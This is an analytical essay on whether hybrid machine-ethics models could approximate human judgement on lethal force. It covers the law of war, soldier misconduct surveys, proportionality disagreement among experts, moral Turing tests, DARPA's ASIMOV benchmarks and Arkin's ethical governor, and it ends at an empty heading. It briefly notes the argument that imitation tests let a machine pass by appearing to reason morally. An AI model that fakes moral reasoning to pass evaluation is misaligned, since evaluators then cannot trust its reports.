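# Can hybrid ethical models reliably approximate human ethical deliberation in combat?

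## What is a hybrid ethical model, and what would it decide in combat?

Machine ethics draws on computer science and moral philosophy to study how to build machines whose choices stay within moral limits. A hybrid ethical model is a decision procedure from this field that combines explicit moral or legal rules with the weighing of outcomes, judgement learned from data, or both. Researchers have proposed such models for hospitals and homes, and since the 2000s for armed robots. In the military case, the decision is whether to use lethal force, and the person who now makes it answers to law, orders and conscience at once. Whether a hybrid could reliably approximate that person's deliberation depends on what "hybrid" means, which varies considerably among authors, and on which parts of the decision people would hand over to it.

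### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches

The standard terms come from *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005). In a top-down approach, the designer chooses principles and then turns them into code. In a bottom-up approach, the designer supplies examples or rewards, and the program learns the pattern from them. A hybrid approach combines the two.

In *Specifying Agent Ethics*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe a top-down system from their own work, a smart-home program that controls the lights and can order an evacuation. It follows the doctrine of double effect, a principle with roots in Catholic theology for acts that have both good and bad consequences. Under the doctrine, an agent may accept a bad side effect if the good outweighs the bad overall, but may not intend the bad effect or use it as the means to the good one. The designers gave people's safety a value of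 +10 and gave the lights being on a value of −1, because lights consume power. They then considered a fire at night, when people could see to leave only if the lights were on. The total was +9, but the program classed the evacuation as impermissible because the lights, a very slightly bad consequence, were the means to a good one. Dennis and Fisher had not foreseen this, and they suspect that many people who read the specification would have missed it too. The team could not agree on a fix at the time. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the power consumption as a by-product of the lights, which takes it out of the causal chain.

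*Have a break from making decisions, have a MARS* (2021) lists GenEth, a program by Anderson and Anderson, among bottom-up systems. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) explains that GenEth is given cases, each of which pairs two actions and marks one as more ethical. Whole numbers record how far each action involves harm, benefit, respect for autonomy and similar features. The program then searches for a general rule that reproduces the marked preferences. People still choose the features, and Charisi and colleagues point out that this is already, to some extent, a choice of moral theory. Purely bottom-up systems may therefore be rarer than the label suggests.

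One hybrid model comes from kidney exchange, where programmes match patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them, and the matching algorithm needs a way to set priorities. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) combines a small amount of theory with learning. The theory is a list of features that people consider morally relevant, gathered from the public, and the system then learns from human judgements how to decide particular cases. The paper acknowledges a limit that matters for any model meant to approximate people, which is that human moral judgements are inconsistent, both between individuals and within one individual, so a learning system can at best predict a subset of them.

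Hybrid models are attractive because top-down and learned systems have different strengths. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) lists formal verification, a mathematical check that a program keeps within its specified rules, as an advantage of top-down design. Learned systems handle messy facts better but are hard to certify. In the smart home example, a proof that the program applied double effect correctly would have succeeded, but a proof that it always evacuates people in a fire would have failed. Dennis and Fisher want designers to attempt both proofs.

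### Three meanings of "hybrid"

Some authors use "hybrid" for a mixture of ethical theories, typically rules combined with the weighing of outcomes. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 48 machines and found that about a quarter combined theories in this way. In its classification, duties dominate in six of the twelve mixed systems, outcomes dominate in one, and the other five have no clear ranking. A ranked system might apply its rules first and compare outcomes only when two rules conflict. That settles many cases, but the designer must specify exactly when to compare outcomes, and the comparison can recommend something that the rules forbid. Where no theory has priority, the designer must still specify what happens when the theories disagree.

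Others use the term for rules combined with learned judgement, as in the kidney exchange. Charisi and colleagues describe several ways to combine the two. A fixed policy could govern any decision that might result in a death while learned preferences govern less serious ones, or the context could determine which applies. A system could also learn to recognise the ethical implications of its actions and then apply a fixed theory to them. The last arrangement fits weapons most naturally, with a trained classifier labelling what the sensors detect and written rules determining what follows from the label. Charisi and colleagues knew of no working hybrid ethical reasoner in 2017. Three years later, Tolmeijer and colleagues classified a little under a quarter of their machines as mixing top-down and bottom-up methods, including some built well before 2017, so the two groups were evidently counting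 different things.

Roboticists also use "hybrid" in a sense unrelated to ethics, for an architecture that couples a slow component that plans to a fast one that reacts. Charisi and colleagues describe a 2016 system of this type. A reasoning program makes discrete choices, and a control layer translates them into continuous movement and returns feedback. The program follows a ranking of ethical principles, such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property", and two principles may share a rank. Other components identify which principles each available action would violate, and the program picks the least bad action under the ranking. It does not learn ethics from examples or add up costs and benefits.

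A system can therefore be hybrid in one sense but not another. The smart home combines rules with outcomes, since double effect includes a numerical balance, but it is purely top-down and was not trained on anything. In their survey, Tolmeijer and colleagues include the reverse case, a medical adviser that Anderson and colleagues built in 2006. It uses a single theory, based on duties, but also learns from cases. The 2016 system is hybrid only in its control architecture. Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, the best-known military design, weighs outcomes within rules and is also part of an architecture that combines planning with reacting. This overlap has helped to blur the meanings of "hybrid" in the military literature. Evidence that one kind of hybrid works is only weak evidence that the others do.

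### What the law asks a model to encode

Military designs take most of their rules from the law of armed conflict. The fullest treaty statement of that law is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977.

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in the fighting, so whether someone may be attacked can depend on what they are doing as well as on whether they wear a uniform. The law also protects anyone who is hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness. A lawful target can therefore become an unlawful one within seconds, perhaps by raising a hand in surrender.

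Proportionality bans attacks expected to cause incidental harm (death, injury or damage to civilians and civilian objects the attacker is not targeting) that is excessive relative to the concrete military advantage the attacker expects. The treaty gives no scale for comparing the two, though later designers have written formulas for it. Precautions are duties of care in planning and carrying out an attack. Attackers must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, give effective warning where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm excessive.

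These rules require different kinds of computation. Distinction and the protection of people hors de combat look like constraints, machine-readable rules that forbid an action when stated conditions hold. Establishing whether those conditions hold is the hard part. Proportionality requires comparing two unlike quantities under uncertainty. Precautions require a search for alternatives, such as another weapon, hour, or angle of approach. The law of war therefore combines fixed prohibitions with weighed outcomes, which partly explains why hybrids appeal to military designers more than any single moral theory does.

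Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when and how its members may use force. They change from mission to mission and are often stricter than the law. A commander may forbid strikes near a particular shrine, or require higher-level approval for certain targets. The law also permits many attacks that it does not require, so a soldier may hold fire on a lawful target as a matter of conscience, because the killing seems pointless or cruel. A model that perfectly encodes the law and the rules of engagement has no instruction on that choice unless someone gives it one.

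### One strike, from objective to assessment

Suppose an armed group fires rockets at a base, and analysts suspect that the group stores them in a warehouse at the edge of a town. US joint doctrine divides planned targeting into a six-phase cycle, and other forces follow similar steps. A model could play one of three roles in most of these steps. It could advise a person by recommending or ranking actions, as a decision-support system does. It could veto an action that a person or another system has proposed. Or it could decide, as an autonomous weapon does when it selects and attacks a target without further human action.

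The commander first sets the objective, which here is to end the rocket fire. Analysts then develop the target by comparing images, intercepts and reports to establish that the warehouse holds rockets, and by checking it against a list of protected sites. Software could advise by estimating how likely the identification is to be correct. A veto is also simple to build at this stage, because a hospital stays on the protected list whatever the tactical gain.

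Planners next compare weapons and timing, and estimate how many civilians each option would endanger. A model could rank the options, and might well evaluate more of them than a tired staff officer would. A commander with the authority to approve the choice, usually with a legal adviser at hand, must then judge whether the expected harm is excessive. A model could provide an assessment, or block approval above some threshold of estimated harm. Letting it decide would replace the commander's judgement where the law is least specific.

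The aircraft is on its way when a van pulls up and a family gets out. The duty to cancel or suspend the attack falls on whoever can still stop it. A veto system on board the aircraft or the munition could abort the attack if it detects the change. An autonomous weapon would have to detect the family, reassess the harm and determine whether to continue, all without human confirmation. After the strike, analysts assess the damage, and their findings could be used to train the model for future estimates.

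The people planning a strike have hours or days to work through these stages, but when a patrol comes under fire from a window, one person has to combine most of them into a single judgment within seconds, without a lawyer.

A model's role determines what kind of mistake it can make. A component that can only veto cannot start an unlawful attack, but it can fail to stop one. It can also wrongly withhold fire while comrades or civilians die, and Tolmeijer and colleagues observe that a decision not to act also has a moral dimension. A model that only advises leaves the final act to a person, who may or may not examine the advice closely. In Tolmeijer and colleagues' survey, the largest group of papers concerned machines that select or carry out actions, while about 15 per cent concerned machines that judge a situation and leave the action to someone else.

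### From *Artificial Morality* to the 2008 naval report

Allen, Smit and Wallach were writing about artificial agents in general. Within three years, *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a study for the US Office of Naval Research, had adopted their division of the field. The study acknowledges Allen and Wallach's counsel.

Lin and colleagues consider how each approach would work in combat. Asimov's fictional laws of robotics fail because the first forbids a robot to injure a human being, and a combat robot may have to kill. A machine that calculates all consequences may not finish in the time available. Machine learning works best with a single clear goal, and gives less clear answers when there are several goals or when information is confusing and incomplete, as in combat. They therefore defend a hybrid architecture that combines some top-down rules with machine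 learning, arguing that people acquire ethical expertise in roughly this way.

Lin and colleagues favour a hybrid based on virtue ethics, which judges an agent's character rather than whether its acts follow rules. A robot would develop its character through experience, and explicit virtues would be used to check and explain its choices. Wallach and Allen's chapter *Merging Top-Down and Bottom-Up* (2009) likewise treats virtues as a hybrid of top-down and bottom-up approaches. Lin and colleagues want a soldier-robot to be fierce towards enemies, helpful to allies and reliable in telling them apart, including in situations that its programmers did not foresee.

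Lin and colleagues give more modest advice for the foreseeable future. Engineers should aim for a "virtuous partial character" and make sure that the robot enters only situations this character can handle. In practice, this means programming the robot to obey the laws of war and the rules of engagement steadfastly, as a stand-in for a full morality. Designers can then avoid arguing over moral theory, and Lin and colleagues think this approach makes clear which actions are legal.

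Steadfast obedience to programmed rules is a top-down design, which is hard to reconcile with the case Lin and colleagues have just made for a hybrid. They warn that no code of conduct or set of rules of engagement can anticipate every situation, and that much is left to "the best judgment of the soldier". The stand-in omits learning, which was supposed to supply that judgement. The claim that the law is clear is also too strong for proportionality, because that rule depends on the word "excessive".

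Following Arkin, they also define success as a machine that "performs better than humans do on the battlefield", above all by committing fewer unlawful acts, rather than one that matches human deliberation. They call this a low bar given how often soldiers break the rules. A robot could meet this standard just by holding fire whenever its rules gave no clear permission, and still be a poor guide to what a thoughtful soldier would have done.

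## How well do people deliberate in combat, and what would count as matching them?

Lin and colleagues thought that soldiers set a low bar because they break the rules so often. How low depends on what soldiers do under fire, which researchers have measured only in part, and on which people serve as the benchmark. A model could match a frightened private at a checkpoint and be far from matching a law professor with an afternoon to think, or the reverse.

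### What goes into the judgement

Soldiers bring rules to a decision, mostly in the form they learned in training. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) describes a course that a US division ran in Iraq in the winter of 2007–08. Leaders went over the law of war, the Army's values and the warning signs of misconduct, then showed film clips for their soldiers to discuss. One clip, from *Black Hawk Down*, is about whether a child is an enemy fighter. In earlier focus groups, many soldiers had said that slide briefings did not work and that they wanted to hear from their own leaders and from people who had deployed before. Advice can therefore reach a soldier long before a decision, as a sense of what the sergeant expects.

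Much of the rest is reading other people. Human Rights Watch, which supports the campaign against autonomous weapons, gives the example of children playing with toy guns near a soldier while their mother looks on in fear. It argues that a human soldier could identify with the mother's fear and the children's game, and so see that there is no threat. Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), breaks this task into four steps. The soldier must see that the mother looks frightened rather than angry, realise that the children are playing, infer that they are not taking part in hostilities, and lower his weapon before he fires in self-defence. Only the third step is a legal conclusion, and it depends on the first two.

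Emotion can help or hinder these steps. Human Rights Watch argues that it helps soldiers recognise fear in others, because people do this partly by having felt fear themselves. Heller accepts that emotions sometimes guide conduct well, but he cites research in which angry soldiers notice less of their surroundings, ignore new information and accept more risk.

In the fourth step, a person who cannot make sense of a situation can often change it by shouting a warning, taking cover, asking for another look from a drone or calling the legal adviser. A soldier can also refuse an order and answer for it later. Most of these actions provide more information or pass the decision to someone better placed to make it. A test that shows a fixed scene and offers only "fire" or "hold" therefore measures a narrower skill than the one soldiers use.

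### What soldiers in Iraq reported

The US Army first asked its troops about battlefield ethics in 2006, in the fourth of the Mental Health Advisory Team surveys in Iraq (MHAT IV). The anonymous survey covered 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines. According to figures reproduced by Warner and colleagues, 37 per cent of the soldiers had insulted or cursed non-combatants to their faces, 13 per cent had unnecessarily damaged or destroyed private property, and 6 per cent had unnecessarily hit or kicked a non-combatant. Only 44 per cent said they would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant. The U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* reports that 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. More than a third of all respondents would have allowed torture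 to save a comrade's life.

A second survey in 2007 found much the same, and the commanding general of one division responded by ordering the course with the film clips. It took 60 to 90 minutes. Senior leaders taught the leaders below them, who then taught their own subordinates, until the whole division had taken part. Warner and colleagues then compared 397 soldiers who had answered the 2007 survey before the training with 421 who answered the same questions three to four months after it. Both groups were random samples from one infantry brigade of about 3,500.

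| Soldiers reporting or agreeing | Before (397) | After (421) |
|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed non-combatants | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| Damaged or destroyed property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Met ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 30.0% | 11.2% |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 41.6% | 64.4% |
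| Would allow torture to save a soldier's life | 38.8% | 27.3% |

All of these changes except the fall in hitting and kicking were statistically significant. However, the brigade had no untrained control group, and anonymity prevented the researchers from tracking individuals. Soldiers who had recently heard their own commanders condemn such conduct may also have been less willing to admit to it. Warner and colleagues point out that time alone would probably have increased misconduct, since soldiers in the wider 2007 survey who had been in Iraq longer reported more of it. That makes a real effect more likely, but it is still unclear how much of the change was in behaviour and how much was in soldiers' willingness to report it.

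In the same data, soldiers who screened positive for post-traumatic stress disorder had about four times the odds of mistreating non-combatants or their property, but the association vanished once the analysis adjusted for combat exposure and other factors. Combat exposure remained a strong predictor, and each extra point on the exposure scale was associated with about 7 per cent higher odds of mistreatment. Soldiers who spent more than 20 hours a week outside the base averaged 19.1 points, against 8.2 for the rest, a gap that corresponds to roughly double the odds. They also met more civilians, so some of the difference may reflect more opportunities for mistreatment.

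These percentages give the share of soldiers who committed a given act at least once over roughly three months. The surveys did not record how many encounters went well, so the percentages are not a human error rate that a machine has to beat. Most of the acts are angry or careless misconduct rather than mistaken targeting, and a soldier who honestly mistook a farmer for a fighter would not be counted. The only survey questions on unlawful killing were about whether respondents would report it. A human baseline for a targeting model would need people's performance on the same decisions that the model faces, which neither survey measured.

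### Heller's idealised human

Heller argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare machines with an imaginary person who perceives accurately, reasons well, keeps fear and anger out of the decision and reliably acts on it. He returns to the example of the children with toy guns and makes the soldier a new recruit who hasn't slept for 36 hours and has recently seen a close friend killed. The fighting around him is loud and hot, and the boys are fifteen. Heller thinks this soldier is very likely to make a serious mistake.

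He supports this with several decades of psychology. He cites a 2001 study of Norwegian military cadets in which 59 per cent of severely sleep-deprived cadets were willing to follow an order to shoot at people whom nobody had positively identified as combatants. He also describes an experiment in which US cadets saw a face and then a brief glimpse of a man holding a gun or a harmless object. They mistook tools for guns more often after seeing Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing. Finally, he reports that anxious police officers in a simulation gave almost twice as many wrong responses as calm ones, and shot about one surrendering suspect in five.

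People with more time and better equipment make mistakes too. In one simulation, operators of Patriot air-defence missiles judged aircraft partly by the order in which clues arrived, and misleading information distorted their judgments more when it came early. In another, naval officers assessing approaching aircraft gave too much weight to evidence that supported their final conclusion, and experienced officers did this as much as trainees. Heller sees the same pattern in real disasters. The captain of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard after forming an early impression that it was hostile. In 2021, a US drone strike in Afghanistan killed ten civilians, seven of them children, because its operators discounted signs that they were watching the wrong car.

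Heller is also sceptical that training can fix this. US and Canadian military reviews found that teaching people about their biases, or telling them to consider the opposite view, does little to improve fast decisions under pressure. This is compatible with Warner and colleagues' results because the two bodies of evidence concern different failures. The course in Iraq seems to have changed what soldiers thought acceptable and what they would report. The studies Heller cites are mostly about what people perceive and infer when they are tired or afraid, and a soldier firmly committed to sparing civilians can still mistake a drill for a gun.

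Heller concludes that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law better than human soldiers ever have. His evidence does not establish this, because he has many measurements of human failings but only an expectation of progress for machines. Some of the human errors he cites also occurred while people were working with machines, including the Patriot operators' misjudgements and the drone strike. A machine that classifies objects can inherit the stereotypes of the people who labelled its training images. It can also repeat one error wherever the same software is in use, whereas tired soldiers tend to fail in different ways. Most of the laboratory tasks also force a quick choice, so participants cannot wait or ask questions.

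Heller grants that in some situations, such as the one with the toy guns, only human soldiers are likely to comply with the law. He adds that being able to judge accurately is different from doing so. That distinction holds despite the reply, and it applies to both sides. Anyone who claims that people would handle a case better than a model should show how real people handled it under the conditions they would face, and those who claim the reverse should run the model on the same case.

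### How far experts disagree

Even calm, rested and well-informed people disagree about proportionality. In *Unreliable protection* (2020), Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues surveyed 289 academic experts in the law and ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 military officers from the United States and Israel, and 960 American laypeople. Everyone read about two attacks, one on the enemy's main headquarters and one on a relatively small airbase. Those who accepted a target as legitimate could rule out any risk to civilians, accept almost any number of civilian deaths, name a maximum, or say that they could not give a reasoned answer.

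The Israel Democracy Institute's *Proportionality in Public Policy* summarises the results. Laypeople chose each of the three substantive answers about equally often. The academics and officers more often named a number, which suggests they understood the principle as a balance. They also permitted more civilian deaths for the headquarters than for the airbase, as the principle implies, while laypeople did not. The researchers varied details that should make no difference, such as the order of the two targets and whether respondents saw a number beforehand. These details swayed the academics as easily as the laypeople, but the officers showed no significant bias.

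The number of civilian deaths people would accept varied widely. For the headquarters, the median was 125 among academics and 50 among officers. The gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles was 450 deaths among academics and 183 among officers. Even the academics' 40th and 60th percentiles were 100 deaths apart. In both groups, Americans accepted more deaths than non-Americans and agreed less with one another.

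An earlier experiment in the same collection suggests where some of the disagreement comes from. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and two colleagues gave 331 lawyers and legal academics each one of sixteen versions of a plan for a targeted killing, which combined four levels of importance for the goal with four levels of severity for the harm to rights. The respondents judged the plan more favourably as the goal became more important and the harm less severe. Political outlook also mattered a great deal, and the probability of calling a plan proportionate was about 91 per cent for hawks, 78 per cent for centrists and 52 per cent for doves. Hawks and doves seem to have responded to the facts in much the same way, but from different starting points.

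Written scenarios probably exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because a commander normally has intelligence on the target, a legal adviser, orders from superiors and some idea of the harm similar strikes have caused. Discussion might bring the numbers closer, although Heller warns that groups under stress can reach agreement by suppressing doubts. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical response to the study, argues that disagreement on this scale casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance at all.

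A designer who wants to write proportionality as a formula is missing a quantity the formula needs. In the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan describes it as a coefficient that would turn military value into a permitted number of deaths. The researchers hoped that experts would supply it, but the experts couldn't. Amichai Cohen, a legal scholar at the institute, responds that proportionality should focus on the process, meaning the steps a force takes before the attack and how it investigates the harm afterwards. A model could support that process without containing the coefficient.

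### Four standards of comparison

"As good as a human" can refer to at least four standards, and a result against one says little about the others.

The claim that machines need only outperform people usually takes the average soldier as its standard. Researchers could in principle measure this standard by giving soldiers and the model the same cases under realistic conditions. But a model that matches average conduct also matches its faults. If tired soldiers shoot at surrendering people in some fraction of cases, a model that does so equally often meets the standard, and few people would want to deploy it on that basis. Armies also don't treat average conduct as acceptable, since they court-martial soldiers who fall far enough short of the rules.

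An expert panel avoids most of the fatigue and fear. It works well where the experts agree, as they presumably would on a marked ambulance with no sign of misuse. On the headquarters attack, the experts' answers vary too widely to be much of a test for a model. The academics' median answer was 125 deaths and the middle half of their answers spanned 450, so their 75th percentile must lie between 450 and 575. A model that allowed 125 deaths and another that allowed 400 would both fall within that middle half, so reporting that either "agrees with experts" would be true but nearly useless.

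The law gives a firmer standard for prohibitions. No survey is needed to establish that attacking a person who has clearly surrendered is unlawful. But the law on proportionality relies on people's judgement about what is excessive, so it doesn't settle the disagreement among the experts. Heller sees no reason to believe that soldiers would do better than machines in the difficult cases. Without an agreed answer, it is equally hard to show that machines do better than soldiers. The law also gives no standard for choosing to hold fire on a lawful target.

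The ideal deliberator knows the relevant facts, reasons without bias, feels the weight of what is at stake and has enough time. Heller says no such person exists, and he is right that it would be unfair to hold only machines to this standard. The standard is still useful because people criticise their own decisions by it. The officers who investigated the 2021 drone strike asked what the operators should have noticed, and even if most operators would have missed it, that was no defence of the judgement. Researchers cannot measure an ideal deliberator directly, but they can come closer by letting rested experts discuss a case, see new evidence and revise their answers, and then recording where they still disagree.

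Average human conduct in combat is too low a target, and ideal deliberation can't be measured. A more workable standard would combine the law's clear prohibitions with the considered judgement of experts where they agree. When experts disagree, a model that gave any single confident verdict would misrepresent human deliberation.

### Verdicts, reasons and paired cases

Once the standard is settled, evaluators must still decide what to compare. The simplest measure is agreement in verdicts, the share of cases in which the model and the people give the same answer, but it is easy to inflate. If holding fire is right in 90 of 100 test scenarios, a program that always holds fire will be right 90 per cent of the time without any deliberation.

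A model agrees with people in reasons if it relies on the same considerations they do. Two officers may both call off a strike, one because the civilian toll would be excessive and the other because she doubts it's the right building. If new intelligence confirms the building, only the second has reason to change her mind. Reasons therefore help to predict how someone will act in the next case, and a model that reaches the same verdicts as people for unrelated reasons may disagree with them as soon as conditions change. But reasons are hard to check, because people don't always know what moved them, and the explanation a program prints may have little connection to the computation that produced its answer. Whether a machine must also *act* for moral reasons is a separate philosophical dispute.

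Paired cases can test for sensitivity to reasons without requiring the tester to trust anyone's explanation. The tester writes two scenarios that differ in one morally relevant fact and checks whether the verdict changes as it should. In the first, a fighter is aiming a rifle at a patrol. In the second, he has thrown the rifle down and raised his hands. The model scores only if it gets both right. The program that always holds fire would score zero on pairs like this, despite its 90 per cent agreement, and one that tossed a coin for each scenario would get about a quarter of the pairs right.

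The method also works with pairs that differ only in something irrelevant, where the verdict should stay the same. The experiment with the US cadets was effectively a test of this kind, since the clothing in the first picture had no bearing on what the man in the second was holding. The Patriot trials were another, since they presented the same clues in a different order.

When Statman and colleagues asked officers to put a number on the harm they would permit, the officers disagreed widely, so they would make a poor benchmark if judged by agreement in their verdicts. But they consistently permitted more harm for the headquarters than for the airbase. A tester could check whether a model's answers change in the same direction, even where no one can say what the correct number is. This seems to be the most promising way to test judgements of proportionality, and it sets a standard that trained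 people have met.

Paired cases have weaknesses too. Someone must decide in advance which facts are relevant, and on contested matters that decision settles part of the dispute. It is also hard to change only one fact between two cases. If every surrender scenario contains the word "surrenders", a language-based model can pass by reacting to the word, but then fail when a wounded man lets go of his rifle without speaking. Good sets of pairs would vary the wording and the scene, and include cases in which the usual sign of surrender is a trick.

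### Moral Turing tests

The best-known proposal for testing a machine's morality as a whole is to see whether anyone can tell it from a person. In *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000), Allen, Varner and Zinser adapted Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge exchanges messages with a hidden human and a hidden machine. In the moral version, they discuss right and wrong, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably identify it. Because a judge might identify the machine by its behaving better than the person, Allen and his colleagues considered a comparative version, in which the judge reads accounts of what each did and says which was less moral.

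The conversational test is poorly suited to combat because it rewards fluent talk about ethics. A weapon could produce an excellent defence of proportionality while misjudging who is in the building. The comparative version suits combat better because it assesses conduct, but its result depends on which human the machine is compared with and how much the judge knows about the circumstances.

The military literature has a more practical related test, often called the Arkin test after Ronald Arkin. A robot passes if it complies with the law and moral limits of war at least as well as human soldiers would in similar circumstances, even if nobody would mistake it for a person. The test combines two of the standards above, using the law to define failure and soldiers' conduct to set the acceptable failure rate. It therefore needs the human baseline that the Iraq surveys did not provide. Like Lin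 and colleagues' standard, it favours a robot that seldom fires.

In *Against the Moral Turing Test* (2016), Arnold and Scheutz argue that a test based on imitation invites deception, because a machine can pass by appearing to reason morally, whatever it is actually doing. They add that it can also pass with reasoning that is poor but typical of people. They want designers to verify the system instead, by making its decision process open to inspection and being accountable for it. Their objection is strong against the conversational test but weaker against paired cases, where the machine has to respond correctly to facts rather than impress a judge. Even a perfect score on paired cases, though, wouldn't show what the machine does outside the test set. Verification has limits too, since the smart-home program applied double effect faithfully and ruled out an evacuation. A combat model would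 therefore need both inspection and testing.

### What ASIMOV set out to measure

The largest recent attempt to quantify these questions is DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024). DARPA, the US military's research agency, invited teams to build benchmarks for the ethics of autonomous weapons. The programme aims to measure how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready a given system is to act in it. It does not build weapons or write their algorithms.

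Teams begin with the US Defense Department's five principles for AI, which call for systems to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They break each principle into things a tester can observe, such as whether the system checked a no-strike list, estimated collateral damage or had an alternative available. They then generate many synthetic scenes, run existing algorithms through them and give each system a readiness level under each principle. The solicitation calls for access to the intermediate steps of a decision as well as its output, which would bring the test closer to comparing reasons than to simply scoring verdicts. It also tries to separate ethical performance from technical performance, so that a system that reasons well about a badly identified target would not lose ethical marks for the identification.

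DARPA planned two 12-month phases and set three measures for the benchmarks. *Coverage* is the share of scenarios that a benchmark can assess accurately, with a target of 80 per cent in the first phase and 95 per cent in the second. *Repeatability* is the share of trials in which the benchmark returns the correct level despite slight variations in the scenario, with targets of 68 and 95 per cent. *Compactness* measures how far a team can cut the number of inputs while keeping most of the coverage, and DARPA left its target open.

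None of these measures compares a system with people. Repeatability resembles a paired test with an irrelevant change, since the score should stay the same when, say, radar replaces an infrared camera. The solicitation sets no equivalent target for cases where a morally relevant fact changes and the score should change too. "Correct level" also assumes that there is a correct answer, and it is unclear where that answer would come from for proportionality. DARPA includes an advisory group on ethical, legal and social implications, which reviews the scenarios and results from a human point of view. But the solicitation treats adherence to the commander's intent as a key part of the values to be measured, which leaves little obvious room for a soldier who refuses to comply.

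By December 2024, DARPA (2024) had awarded seven contracts to recipients including Lockheed Martin, RTX and the University of New South Wales. ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* describes the university's joint project with Arizona State, in which philosophers, lawyers, psychologists and engineers assess particular systems instead of autonomous weapons in general. The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

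Outsiders have doubted it more strongly. Peter Asaro, a philosopher and vice chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, told The New Republic that ethics is not quantitative and that people develop moral character by making poor decisions and learning from them. In the same article, Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at DARPA, gave a more modest defence. She thought it would be useful to show more definitively whether a computer can capture ethics, which would make even a well-documented failure worthwhile. DARPA's public page, *ASIMOV*, sets out the programme's aims but gives no scores for any system, so the programme has so far contributed a method of measurement but no evidence that a hybrid matches human judgement.

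### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose that a good benchmark exists and a model gets through it without a single failure. How much this proves depends on the number of trials. Let *p* be the model's true failure rate. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

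(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the solution is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A model that passes 38 trials without failure could therefore have a failure rate of up to 7.9 per cent. With 136 such trials, the bound is 2.2 per cent. Lowering the bound to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without failure, or roughly 4,700 with one failure.

By the same formula, a model that fails once in 50 cases has a 46 per cent chance of a perfect score on 38 trials and about a 6 per cent chance on 136. If careful soldiers erred once in 1,000 comparable decisions, even a perfect score on either test would not show that a model was as good as they were.

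These figures assume that the trials are independent and representative, and both are hard to achieve in combat tests. Fifty versions of one checkpoint scene, with different weather and clothing, may all depend on the same ability and so count for far fewer than fifty independent trials. The two halves of a paired case are related by design, so a tester should count the pair once. Representative trials would have to resemble the situations in which the model will be used, in roughly the proportions in which they arise, but an enemy has a strong incentive to create situations that the testers left out. For example, an enemy who learns that a weapon never fires on a person with a raised hand will start raising hands. The bound of 3/*n* applies only to the population of cases that the testers sampled.

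## How does a rule-based ethical governor decide whether to fire?

An ethical governor is a component that checks each use of force a robot proposes and can block or alter it. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, developed the best-known example with his students and colleagues. They published its rules, its algorithm and two worked demonstrations, so readers can trace its decisions. The US Army Research Office funded the work with a three-year, $300,000 grant, according to Communications of the ACM. In his final report to that office, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), Arkin describes the aim as an artificial "conscience" that limits what an armed robot may do.

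### Arkin's case for building it

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin is convinced that robots "can perform more ethically than human soldiers", though he does not expect any robot to be perfectly ethical in battle. He gives six reasons. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when unsure of a target. It will eventually have better sensors than a person. It has no fear or anger to cloud its judgement. It need not fit new information to an expected story, a human tendency that he thinks contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an airliner. It can combine more sources of information in the time available. A robot working alongside soldiers could also report their misconduct, and its presence alone might discourage some of it.

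The point about self-protection is the most persuasive because it depends on a design choice, whereas the reasons about sensors and speed are forecasts about future technology. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, go further and say that an ethical robot must value civilian lives above its own survival. They concede that nothing guarantees an army will build it that way, and an army with few robots and a tight budget might well not.

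For the human side of the comparison, Arkin relies heavily on the 2006 survey of troops in Iraq, which measured misconduct and attitudes rather than targeting errors. He also counts not firing as a human failing, citing a Second World War study in which only 15 per cent of the soldiers interviewed had fired at enemy positions during an engagement. Historians have since disputed that study. Some of those men may have been frightened or badly placed, but others may have been unwilling to kill, and it isn't obvious that a robot without that reluctance would be more ethical.

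Arkin's project also ran an online survey of soldiers, roboticists, policymakers and the public. Two-thirds of respondents wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers, and 59 per cent thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it found unethical. Engineers can use the governor to build in such a refusal.

### From sensor data to permission

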